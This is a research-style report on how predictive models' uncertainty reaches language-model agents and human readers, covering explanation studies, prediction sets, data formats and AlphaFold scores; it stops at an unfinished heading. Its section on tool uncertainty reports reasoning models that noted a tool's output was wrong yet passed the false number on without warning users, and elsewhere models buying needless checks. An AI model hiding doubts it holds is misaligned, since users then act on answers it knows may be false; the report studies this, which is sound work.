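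Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write one-paragraph explanations for people whom a classifier had turned down, for example for a loan. Each prompt contained the person's details, the averages among accepted applicants and the three largest SHAP values. Particular feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements. Because those values were more common in some social groups, those groups received less accurate explanations. Using a more faithful model removed this disparity. When the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or age, the models also explained less to some groups or described them more negatively.

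Van den Bulck and colleagues describe the paragraphs as stories that link features to the decision by cause and effect. SHAP values don't identify causes, so a fluent paragraph can lead its reader to a conclusion that the values don't support, no matter which writer produced it.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found no improvement in readers' decision accuracy from prose explanations on any of five tasks. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, models from 2024 and early 2025, standing in for people without statistical training. The same two models had written the explanations.

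In the first task, a reader saw a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use and had to say whether its error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or more. Readers with only the input features and the forecast were right 35.8% of the time. Adding SHAP values and the model's typical error raised this to 41.7%, and adding the prose lowered it to 39.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 3.33 to 3.81 with the numbers and to 3.92 with the prose.

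The task may have been too hard for any reader. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had errors between 5% and 15%, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the readers in any condition. Attributions also contain no information about actual outcomes, so there was little reason to expect them to help. The confidence ratings are more informative, because they rose while accuracy hardly changed.

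Other tasks in the study gave similar results. Lukassen and colleagues compared the real explanations with placebo text and concluded that the presence of text raised confidence, not its content. When they gave the forecasting model unusual inputs, the explanations made readers less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable. A well-written account of why a slurry pump has 40 days left could likewise make a maintenance agent less likely to question the forecast, even if the model was trained only on water pumps.

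### Exact probabilities and stated costs

All of these experiments leave the agent to guess how reliable its source is. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, removed most of the guesswork. They wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, pay for a check or take over the job. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers can calculate the best action exactly. The expected cost of an action a after a history h is

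Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o)

Here c is the immediate cost, o is the feedback the agent might see next, and V is the lowest expected cost achievable from then on. An action is correct if no other action has a lower Q.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models, chose correctly in 99.0% of decisions and made no mistakes in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The other six scored between 80.9% and 93.2%. GPT-6 Luna, from a newer series, scored 91.0%, so a later version number does not guarantee better decisions.

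The models often bought checks that cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source for 0.30, which lowers the expected later loss by 0.046. Six of the seven models bought the test. Across 32 scenarios where checking was a mistake, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. For 61 of the 108 needless checks that the models bought, no result could have changed the later decisions. An agent makes this mistake if, for example, it orders a vibration test on a pump that it will inspect whatever the result.

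The models also tended to react in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice is the basic contract after a partner's success and a contract that pays for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. Similarly, a "Low" reliability label had reduced adoption, but by too little. Checking only whether an agent responds to uncertainty would miss both errors.

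In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, calculated from the rules and the feedback so far. These are close to the theory's ideal metadata, a perfectly calibrated distribution. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Each model made one more correct decision overall, out of 59 comparable decisions for Luna and 46 for Haiku. Better probabilities help a model little if it can't weigh them with the consequences to make a choice.

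These scenarios test calculation more than judgement, because their probabilities are correct by construction, whereas a maintenance agent has to judge whether a stated 5% is accurate for a particular pump. Chu and Huang wrote all the scenarios themselves and ran each one once per model. Still, Sol's result weakens the pessimistic reading of the experiments with small models. Wang and Vemuri found that agreement with the tool rose from 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for one with 7 billion, and they concluded that capability deepens deference. But their larger model was small even by 2024 standards, and it was right to defer more in their test because the tool was more accurate than the model. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool.

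The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and might handle labels much better than the six models that Yang and colleagues tested. Agents in the experiments received labels, scores or probabilities but no intervals, so the results don't show how an agent would act on a range such as 26 to 54 days. The nearest case is the forecasting task of Lukassen and colleagues, where readers who were told the model's typical error were right 39.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% without that information.

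### How a tool's uncertainty becomes the agent's

An agent that bases its answer on a tool's output should be no surer of the answer than the output allows. Suppose a diagnostic model gives a 90% chance of bearing wear and a 10% chance of a seal leak, and the maintenance agent recommends sending a bearing kit. The kit fixes the pump 95% of the time if the fault is bearing wear and 20% of the time if it is a seal leak. The chance that the recommendation works is the average over the tool's possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

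0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875

An agent that received only the label "bearing wear" would state a probability of 95%. With the true fault in place of the candidate models, the earlier formula for noise and ignorance splits the total uncertainty of 0.54 bits into 0.33 bits of noise and 0.21 bits from not knowing the fault. The agent leaves out the second part when the tool passes on only a label. The loss compounds over several steps. If a conclusion needs three independent intermediate results, each right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

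An agent rarely knows a figure like the 95%, but an engineer can find the average by running the agent once with "bearing wear" as the tool's result and once with "seal leak", then weighting the two answers by 0.9 and 0.1. If both runs produce the same recommendation, the tool's uncertainty doesn't affect the decision; otherwise, the recommendation's safety depends on whether the diagnosis is right.

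Rerunning the agent without changing the tool's result does not reveal whether that result is wrong. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by having an agent answer each question 20 times with a search tool, grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. If 18 answers agree and two differ, the entropy is low but not zero. The entropy captures doubt that makes the agent's behaviour vary. A tool that returns the same wrong label 20 times adds nothing to it, so low entropy may mean only that the tool is consistent.

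Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a tool's errors affect the agent using it. In one test, six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. They were right 98.4% of the time when both the search and the code tool worked, and 19.8% of the time when both returned false results. At a plant where both tools worked in 90% of cases and both returned false results in the rest, such an agent would be right in about 0.9 × 98.4% + 0.1 × 19.8% = 90.5% of cases, almost exactly as often as its tools.

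An agent can also doubt a tool's output without reporting that doubt. In the arithmetic test, two Qwen models that write out their reasoning noted a problem with the output in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they still gave the false number. In most of those runs, the reasoning contained the correct value. One of the two never warned the user, and the other did so in 7% of cases. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. A scheduling program that reads such an answer would usually receive the false number without a warning.

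### A score, an internal signal or a rule in code

Shi and colleagues call this loss confidence laundering, in which an interface reduces an uncertain state to a single tidy output. For example, one agent may give its chosen search query a 95% chance of being the best, while another gives the same query 36%, against 34% and 30% for two rivals. Both send the same query, so a downstream agent can't tell the two cases apart. Shi and colleagues doubt that a score is enough, because one number merges different kinds of uncertainty and doesn't show how to respond to them. They propose passing on part of the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it generates text.

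Researchers tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require several facts. They labelled each question as uncertain or not by the entropy of the 20 answers to it, then measured how well a program could recover the label from what the agent passed on.

| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A single score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
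| A description in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden state preserved the most information about the model's uncertainty, but the comparison depends on which score the agent sends. The researchers computed the label from the entropy of the 20 answers, so sending that entropy would recover the label perfectly, though it would require 20 runs. In their own example, scores of 0.95 and 0.36 would also have distinguished the two agents. The label also measures whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, so the table doesn't show that a downstream agent would make better decisions with the hidden state.

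Other evidence suggests that agents can have such a signal internally and fail to act on it. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models at the moment after a tool's result arrived. Among the results that the models went on to accept, the classifiers separated true from false almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. Pushing the internal state in the direction associated with false results helped Qwen3-30B a little. It adopted 45% of false results instead of 58%, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 29%. The other two models showed no comparable gain, and a strong push made all three worse even when the tool was right.

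Passing hidden states is also impractical for most predictive models. Shi and colleagues note that their method needs access to the model's internals and two compatible models, and that people can't read the signal. An XGBoost model of pump failures has no hidden state that a language model could take in, and a supplier who sells predictions over a network sends text or structured data. Where one team controls both models, the method's effect on decisions is worth testing.

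The alternative is to have code make the decision instead of the agent. For a yes-or-no inspection with known costs, the best response is to compare a calibrated probability with the threshold, which a line of code does without error. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, too, their own program computes the correct action, which most of the models sometimes missed. In the study by Dasula and colleagues, always using XGBoost's answer would have beaten every prompt.

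But a rule is limited by the information it uses. Wang and Vemuri tried one that ignored the network whenever more than 40% of a paper's labelled neighbours agreed on a class. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for papers whose neighbours mostly shared their class and fell from 29% to 18% for those whose neighbours mostly didn't, which left the average slightly lower. A rule also can't interpret a technician's note that a colleague replaced the seal last week, and interpreting such notes is the main reason to include a language model.

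Code can compare the 5% with the plant's threshold and send any pump with an unfamiliar-input flag to a person, so that neither step depends on how a language model interprets a number in its prompt. The agent can then look for facts the predictor didn't have, such as the new seal, and propose an exception with its reason attached. The experiments support using code for the first two steps fairly well. They offer little evidence on how good the agent's exceptions would be, because most of them gave the agent no relevant information that the predictor lacked.

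## Experiments with people as readers

If a rule sends an unfamiliar pump to a person, someone still has to decide what that person should see. Researchers have studied this question longer than they have studied language-model agents, and often with better experimental designs. In the strongest trials, they randomly assigned hundreds of people to different displays of the same model's predictions and registered their analysis plans before collecting data. Most participants were paid volunteers doing tasks that need no special training, so the results may not hold for an experienced technician.

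### Prediction sets and fixed lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues gave 450 people one of three tasks. Participants identified an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a highlighted name in a sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the sets to that of the three-label lists, at 92% to 98% depending on the task. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and a longer set meant the model was less sure.

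People with sets were more accurate than people with lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists. People with sets were clearly faster than people without help on only one task.

Sets helped most when they contained a single label, which indicated high model confidence. When the researchers used a less efficient method on the comments, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, fewer sets had a single label, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

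No group saw the model's probabilities, so the trial didn't test whether sets work better than calibrated probabilities, the comparison that matters for Hullman and colleagues' objection to sets. The model alone was also more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks. It was right on 67.2% of the comments. The researchers departed from their registered plan by replacing a dataset that contained non-English text and using a simpler statistical test, but neither change is likely to explain a result that appeared on all three tasks.

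*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people each labelled 16 images from a choice of 1,000 labels. Twelve of the images were distorted by effects such as blur, frost or snow, which made them unlike the training data. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top label with its confidence score, its top ten labels with scores, or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target.

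Sets did not help on easy images. On distorted images that the model still found easy, people who saw sets were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for people who saw only the top label. On hard, undistorted images, accuracy was 74% when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged about 50. The table gives accuracy on the hard distorted images.

| Average size of the sets | No prediction | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
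|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets contained the right label for 90% of the images in each row, while the top ten labels contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. In the second row, people without help were right about half the time, and the model's top label was right for one image in ten. Showing people the top ten labels, which usually didn't include the right one, lowered their accuracy by 22 points, and showing them the sets did not improve it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions in such cases. If a slurry pump is unlike any in the model's training data, a technician might do better with the raw readings and the warning flag than with a prediction of "40 days".

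The prediction sets remained reliable because this method adds labels when the model's scores are spread out, and the distortions spread them out. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, and a model that stayed confident on unfamiliar inputs would have returned small sets that missed the correct label.

### Unequal help across groups

Prediction sets can help people more with some cases than with others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 600 people identified occupations from photos, occupations from biographies, or emotions from voices. Some saw sets with 90% coverage overall, and others saw sets calibrated separately for each group of people in the data, as in the water and slurry example.

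For photos, the groups were based on age. With a single calibration, sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photos of younger people and by 6% for photos of people of unknown age, a gap of 26% (1.34/1.06 = 1.26). With separate calibration, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for the unknown group, which widened the gap to 51%. The gap also widened on the other two tasks. Some of the individual effects, including the 9% fall, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the main evidence is the agreement among the three tasks.

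The reason is the size of the sets. Separate calibration cut the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points. This required larger sets for the groups that were hard for the model, and the largest difference in average set size grew from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. People gain little from a large set, so these groups got the least help even though they needed it most.

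Cresswell and colleagues recommend making sets equally long for every group instead. With the same model, sets for the hard groups would then omit the right answer more often. The trial measured only whether people named the one right answer, which favours short sets. A technician who loads parts for every fault in the set needs coverage more than a short list, because the extra parts only take up some space in the van.

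### Confidence scores and feature explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted others' incomes with a model's help. Showing them the model's confidence score led them to rely on the model more selectively, which brought their trust closer to its reliability. Showing how each feature contributed to the prediction did not have this effect. The confidence score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, however. Any gain in accuracy depends on whether people know something that lets them correct the model's errors.

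In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) paired participants with an AI of similar accuracy, so that each could correct the other. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reviews other studies, several of which also found that people relied more on wrong predictions when they saw feature explanations than when they saw the predictions alone. One suggested cause is that explanations take effort to check. Measures that slow people down and make them think have reduced this reliance, but people liked the systems less.

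*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to this gap. The experiments with and without them also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomized trial, but its result agrees with those of such trials.

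### Explaining by similar past cases

An explanation can show similar past cases instead of listing influential features. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation with 26 people, who thought aloud while predicting incomes from census records and occupations from biographies. One display gave the AI's prediction with a weight for each feature. The other gave the prediction with two similar training cases, each shown with its true answer and the AI's prediction for it.

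Feature explanations did not make people more accurate than they were without the AI, and led them to accept wrong predictions. When shown similar cases, people relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI did alone.

The recordings suggest why. People overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the answer, when they saw it using a feature in a way that made no sense, or when they thought AI handles that kind of case badly. A feature explanation helps mainly with the second, and only if the reader already knows how the feature should count. A technician who sees "vibration +4" has to know whether +4 is too much. Similar cases let people form their own view first, and the true answers showed them where the AI had gone wrong.

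Similar cases also show actual outcomes, which attributions leave out. Suppose a model predicts that a pump will last 40 days and returns the two most similar past pumps. It predicted 42 days for one, which lasted 15, and 38 days for the other, which lasted 20. The two cases suggest that 40 days is too long, but they are a small sample. If the model's 90% intervals are correct and the misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two past pumps falls outside its interval.

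The trial was small, and its participants were unusual in that nearly three-quarters had often used machine learning or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud also probably made them pay more attention than they would at work. Similar cases did better than feature weights, but the trial did not compare either explanation with the prediction alone, so it does not show how much either one added. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which examples did worse than feature explanations, though it used other tasks and another kind of example.

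### Language models as stand-ins for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to run them on language models instead. These studies also show which findings might hold for an agent that reads predictions. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the trial on unequal help with models in place of the participants. The 60,000 answers for one task cost $0.82, whereas the researchers paid people about £1,500 for the original trial. The table compares the gap in benefit between the most-helped and least-helped groups.

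| Task | People, single calibration | People, separate calibration | Models, single calibration | Models, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photo | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupation from biography | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Emotion from voice | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Separate calibration gave the larger gap for both models and people on every task, but the sizes of the gaps differ widely. The agreement on biographies is partly the result of an adjustment that Liu and colleagues added so that the models' results would reflect the pattern found in people. The adjustment accounts for how often each answer came from the set. Without it, the order reversed, with gaps of 27% for single calibration and 10% for separate calibration.

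The models mostly followed the prediction sets more closely than people did. For biographies of men under single calibration, the model chose a label from the set 98.2% of the time and people did so 93.9% of the time. In early experiments, more capable models followed the sets even more closely. In the 2024 trial of sets and lists, people chose from the set about as often as its stated coverage warranted, for example 95% of the time at 94% coverage. They had 20 practice cases and saw the right answer after every case, but an agent reading a prediction usually doesn't learn the right answer.

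In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) asked more directly whether models react to explanations as people do. They adapted five human studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the ranking of conditions by people's results with the ranking by models' results. One of the studies used the income task of Chen and colleagues, in which people did best with similar cases, next best without the AI and worst with feature weights.

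Four models reproduced this order exactly, nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, and one had a tie. A swap is weak evidence of agreement, because half of the six possible orders match the human order at least that well. It is also a serious difference, because either similar cases no longer came first or feature weights no longer did worse than no help. The human order comes from only 26 people. On the biography task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only a little, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results.

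The other studies had similar results. In one, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a medical model by editing its training data. Those who saw both a summary of the data and SHAP-based explanations did best, and those who saw only the explanations did worst. Twelve of the 14 models ranked the displays in roughly the human order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which did well on the income task, came closer to the reverse order.

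Across 26 comparisons, models agreed with people more often when the difference between the human averages was larger (rank correlation 0.54). A large advantage of one display over another is therefore the finding most likely to carry over from people to a language-model agent. The size of the advantage and the degree of reliance are much less likely to carry over. An agent that nearly always picks from the set it receives will rarely notice when the set is wrong, so it may need an instruction to check the set even if people don't need one.

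People given sets of 50 labels probably did worse because reading them took effort, which may matter less to a language model. None of these trials tested that, and none gave people or models a numerical interval.

Similar past cases are the most promising addition to a record that both people and agents will read, but there is little evidence for them. The adapted income trial, like the original, compared them with no AI advice, not with the prediction alone. A plant could make that comparison by giving its own agent past pumps with known outcomes, once with only the prediction and once with two similar cases added, and counting how often the agent accepts a wrong estimate under each condition.

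## What systems in use report, and how it has held up

Programs usually exchange predictions in a fixed format, and metadata that the format has no field for tends to get lost. Five published formats differ widely in which metadata they have fields for. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the hubs that collect epidemic forecasts have supplied such metadata to other programs for years.

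### Tool results and agent messages

The Model Context Protocol's schema gives a tool result four main parts: blocks of content such as text, an optional structured value, an error flag and an open slot for extra metadata. None is specifically for uncertainty. A tool's author can put a probability or an interval in the structured value, which can hold any data, and can publish an output schema that lists the fields and their types. The protocol's page on tools requires the server to follow that schema and advises the client to check results against it. This check can catch a missing field but can miss a wrong number. For example, if a field's type is number, a probability of 0.05 reported as 5 passes unless the schema also sets a maximum of 1.

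Adding a field doesn't guarantee that the agent receives it. In one of the specification's examples, the structured value holds two users' identifiers, names and email addresses, but the accompanying text omits the identifiers. If a pump tool similarly shortened its text to "40 days left", an agent whose client passes on only the text would not receive the interval around that estimate.

Some existing fields are easy to mistake for uncertainty metadata. A content block can have a priority between 0 and 1, which measures its importance, not its likelihood of being right. The error flag marks only failed calls, so a call that returns a wrong prediction still counts as a success. Servers should also include their name and version, but the version is that of the server software. Nobody verifies it, and under the schema, clients should not change their behaviour because of it. A plant needs a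 separate field to learn when its supplier has retrained the model.

A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new tool labels. Their titles mention trust, sensitivity, governance, unsafe output and secrets, but not uncertainty. Other protocols also have this gap. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most handle message delivery and structure well but offer little support for checking that both sides understand a message the same way. Developers then have to do this checking in prompts and custom code.

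One proposal, *MARC* (c4tz, 2026), addresses uncertainty directly by defining a common record for language models and agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than a standard, and expires on 4 November 2026. Each record contains a confidence band (low, medium or high), the main source of uncertainty, and the action chosen in response, such as answering, retrieving evidence or escalating to a person. The source is chosen from a list of five: an ambiguous request, missing evidence, limited capability, conflicting evidence or a safety constraint. Another field specifies what the band refers to, so that readers don't mistake high confidence that escalation is the right action for high confidence in an answer.

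Like a bare label, a band can hide differences that matter to the receiver's decision. If a sender's "high" band starts at 80%, "healthy" answers at 82% and 99% both fall in it, but the maintenance agent, with its 10% threshold, should inspect only the first pump. Each sender sets its own boundaries and must document them, and c4tz warns receivers not to assume that "high" means the same thing across systems. The record has no field for an interval around a numerical prediction, and its version field identifies the record format, not the model.

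### Health, toxicology and calibration records

FHIR is the organization HL7's standard for exchanging health records. *Resource RiskAssessment* describes the FHIR record for predicted outcomes, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack. For each outcome, the record can hold a probability or a range of probabilities, a qualitative risk, the risk relative to the population's, the period the prediction covers and a free-text rationale. It can also link to the data behind the assessment and to the device that made it. Only the patient (or group) and the record's status are mandatory, so a record without a probability is valid.

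There is no field for what the range means. A range of 2% to 8% could be a 90% interval for the average risk among similar patients or the spread of several models' predictions, and a program reading it can't tell which.

The probability field also allows the confusion between fractions and percentages that led the fixed rule to order needless pump inspections. In the current release, the only check on a decimal probability is that it must not exceed 100. If a system sends 0.05 to mean 5%, the value passes the check, and the receiver may read it as 0.05%. In the ballot draft of the next release, HL7's *Resource RiskAssessment* adds a number with a unit, so that the percent sign is sent with the value.

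Toxicology has the most developed methods for handling unfamiliar inputs. Regulators accept some predictions from (Q)SAR models, which estimate a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), assessors judge each prediction as well as the model, because a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. They check whether the input was correct, whether the substance lies within the model's applicability domain, whether the prediction is reliable and whether it suits the regulatory purpose.

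The applicability domain is the range of cases for which the developers consider the model usable, which they might define by chemical class and limits on physical properties. If a substance is clearly outside it, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. The assessor might make an exception if, for example, no laboratory test is technically feasible and the regulator still needs a number. Under the same rule, a plant would discard a water-pump model's estimate for a slurry pump, rather than just flag it, unless someone could justify using it.

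Even when a substance is inside the domain, assessors need to check that the prediction is reliable. They look at how well the model predicted similar substances with known test results, preferably ones outside its training data. This resembles the display of similar past cases that helped people in the trial by Chen and colleagues. Assessors are also wary of "no effect" results from models that search for fragments known to be harmful, because such a model can return this result either when the substance is harmless or when it contains a fragment that the model does not cover.

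Each element of the assessment receives a weight and an uncertainty of low, medium or high, and the assessor combines them into an overall level. The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the purpose. Worth presented an earlier version of the reporting form for single predictions and described its final judgement as partly a policy decision, because it takes into account the consequence of being wrong. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a form for results that combine several predictions.

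Measurement laboratories have the most precisely defined fields for reporting uncertainty. A digital calibration certificate is a machine-readable record of how accurate an instrument is. *Advanced metrological knowledge representation in the D-SI metadata model* (Hutzschenreuter, Bernien and colleagues, 2025) describes D-SI, the data model these certificates use. In D-SI, a value must have a unit and can also have a standard uncertainty (a standard deviation) or an interval with its coverage probability.

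The model also has a field for the kind of quantity, because units alone can mislead a program. Radioactive decay in becquerels and frequency in hertz both reduce to "per second", but adding them makes no sense. Hutzschenreuter and colleagues also propose writing the distribution as a short code, such as one for a normal distribution with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.002. A program can then calculate any quantile it needs, such as the 5% quantile, which here is 0.01 − 1.645 × 0.002 = 0.0067.

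They also propose recording which uncertainties share a source. For example, a laboratory estimates the gas flow of a test leak from two reference leaks, both calibrated with the same piston-like device. An error in the device's area shifts both references in the same direction. Treating the two as independent gives a standard uncertainty of 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ newton-metres per second, and including the shared error gives 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The technician who combined two estimates based on the same vibration made a more serious version of this mistake, and a record of shared sources would have made it visible.

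| Format | Value | Interval and its level | Distribution | Out-of-domain flag | Model version | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | any | only if the tool's author adds it | only if added | only if added | server software only | only if added |
| MARC | answer | band, no interval | no | no; "limited capability" is the nearest | no | source of uncertainty, next step |
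| FHIR risk assessment | probability | range without a level | no | no | through the linked device record | free text |
| OECD framework | predicted property | low, medium or high uncertainty | no | yes | yes | mechanism, similar substances |
| D-SI | value with unit | yes, with level | yes | no | no | no |

No format has an entry in every column. Toxicologists have a rule for unfamiliar cases but grade uncertainty coarsely, while measurement laboratories report exact uncertainties but have no flag for unfamiliar cases. It is also unclear from the specifications how often senders fill in the optional fields, or whether the values are right.

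### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions, and programs in many laboratories use its confidence scores to decide which predictions to keep.

AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well its prediction would match the true structure around that residue. The match is calculated from the distances between the residue and its neighbours within 15 ångströms (Å; one Å is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). It is the average of four percentages: the shares of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For example, shares of 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% give 82.5.

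Because pLDDT depends only on nearby distances, both halves of a protein can score 95 even if AlphaFold has placed them wrongly relative to each other. The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates this kind of error. For each pair of residues, it gives the expected error in one residue's position, in Å, when the predicted and true structures are aligned at the other. AlphaFold calculates a probability for each of 64 ranges of error, but its standard output gives only the average.

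For proteins that bind to each other, a score called ipTM condenses the errors between the two chains into a number from 0 to 1. An error of e contributes

1 / (1 + (e / d₀)²)

where d₀ is a scale that grows with the length of the proteins and is about 6.4 Å for 300 residues. An error of 2 Å contributes 0.91 and an error of 10 Å contributes 0.29. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the database, advises users to treat values above 0.8 as confident predictions and values below 0.6 as probable failures.

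On average, pLDDT is close to the accuracy it forecasts. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared the two for 10,795 protein chains with known structures. The best-fitting line was

measured score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a measured score of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves considerable scatter around the line. The comparison also covers only proteins whose structures experimenters had managed to determine, and these tend to have stable shapes.

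A low AlphaFold confidence score can mean that the model lacks the information to place a residue (ignorance) or that the residue has no fixed position (noise), as in long stretches of many human proteins. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two, but biologists have found very low scores useful for locating the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold can also give high confidence scores to inaccurate predictions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared its predictions directly with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Predictions with the highest confidence typically had about twice the error of high-quality experimental structures, and roughly a tenth of them had errors large enough to rule out detailed uses such as drug design.

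Some proteins switch between two stable shapes. Chakravarty and Porter (2022), in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*, found that 94% of predictions for a set of these proteins matched one known shape but not the other. Yet AlphaFold2's confidence score, pLDDT, was moderate to high for 74% of the residues that change shape. pLDDT estimates agreement with one structure, so it can't show that a second exists.

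### Filtering designed proteins

Protein design software filters candidates by these scores automatically. A program proposes thousands of new proteins meant to bind a target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. AlphaFold then predicts the structure of each design together with its target, and a common rule keeps only designs with an average PAE between the two chains below 10 Å. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (Bennett, Coventry and colleagues, 2023) reported that filters of this kind raised the share of designs that worked in the laboratory nearly tenfold.

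Even a good filter can pass mostly failures when working designs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs would bind, and the filter passes 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest. About 59 designs go to the laboratory, and 9 of them (15%) bind.

In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025), Overath, Rygaard and colleagues pooled such laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets. Overall, 11.6% of the designs bound. They predicted every complex again with several models and compared more than 200 features as predictors of success. The best single predictor was ipSAE, which is calculated from AlphaFold 3's predicted errors. Its average precision, which measures how strongly working designs cluster at the top of a ranking, was 1.4 times that of the PAE average that most pipelines had used.

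ipSAE's advantage is that it counts only pairs of residues with a low predicted error, so a floppy tail far from the binding site has little effect on the score. ipTM averages over whole chains, so the same tail lowers it. For example, if the 100 residues of a compact protein contribute 0.9 each, its ipTM is about 0.9. Adding a tail of 100 residues that contribute 0.1 each lowers it to about 0.5, which the usual guidance treats as a probable failure, although the binding site hasn't changed.

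The pooled data probably understate how informative the scores are, because designers had already filtered out many designs before testing, and nobody knows how many of those would have bound. The plant that inspects every pump above its threshold has the same problem.

Filtering also becomes less reliable when the designer optimizes for the score itself. BindCraft (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*) changes a protein's sequence step by step to raise AlphaFold's confidence in the complex. A high score from the same model is then no longer an independent check, so BindCraft predicts the finished designs again with a version of AlphaFold trained on single proteins. Between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target, so optimizing for a confidence score can succeed. However, both versions come from the same developer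 and use similar data, so they may share errors that the second check can't find.

### Coverage in epidemic forecasting hubs

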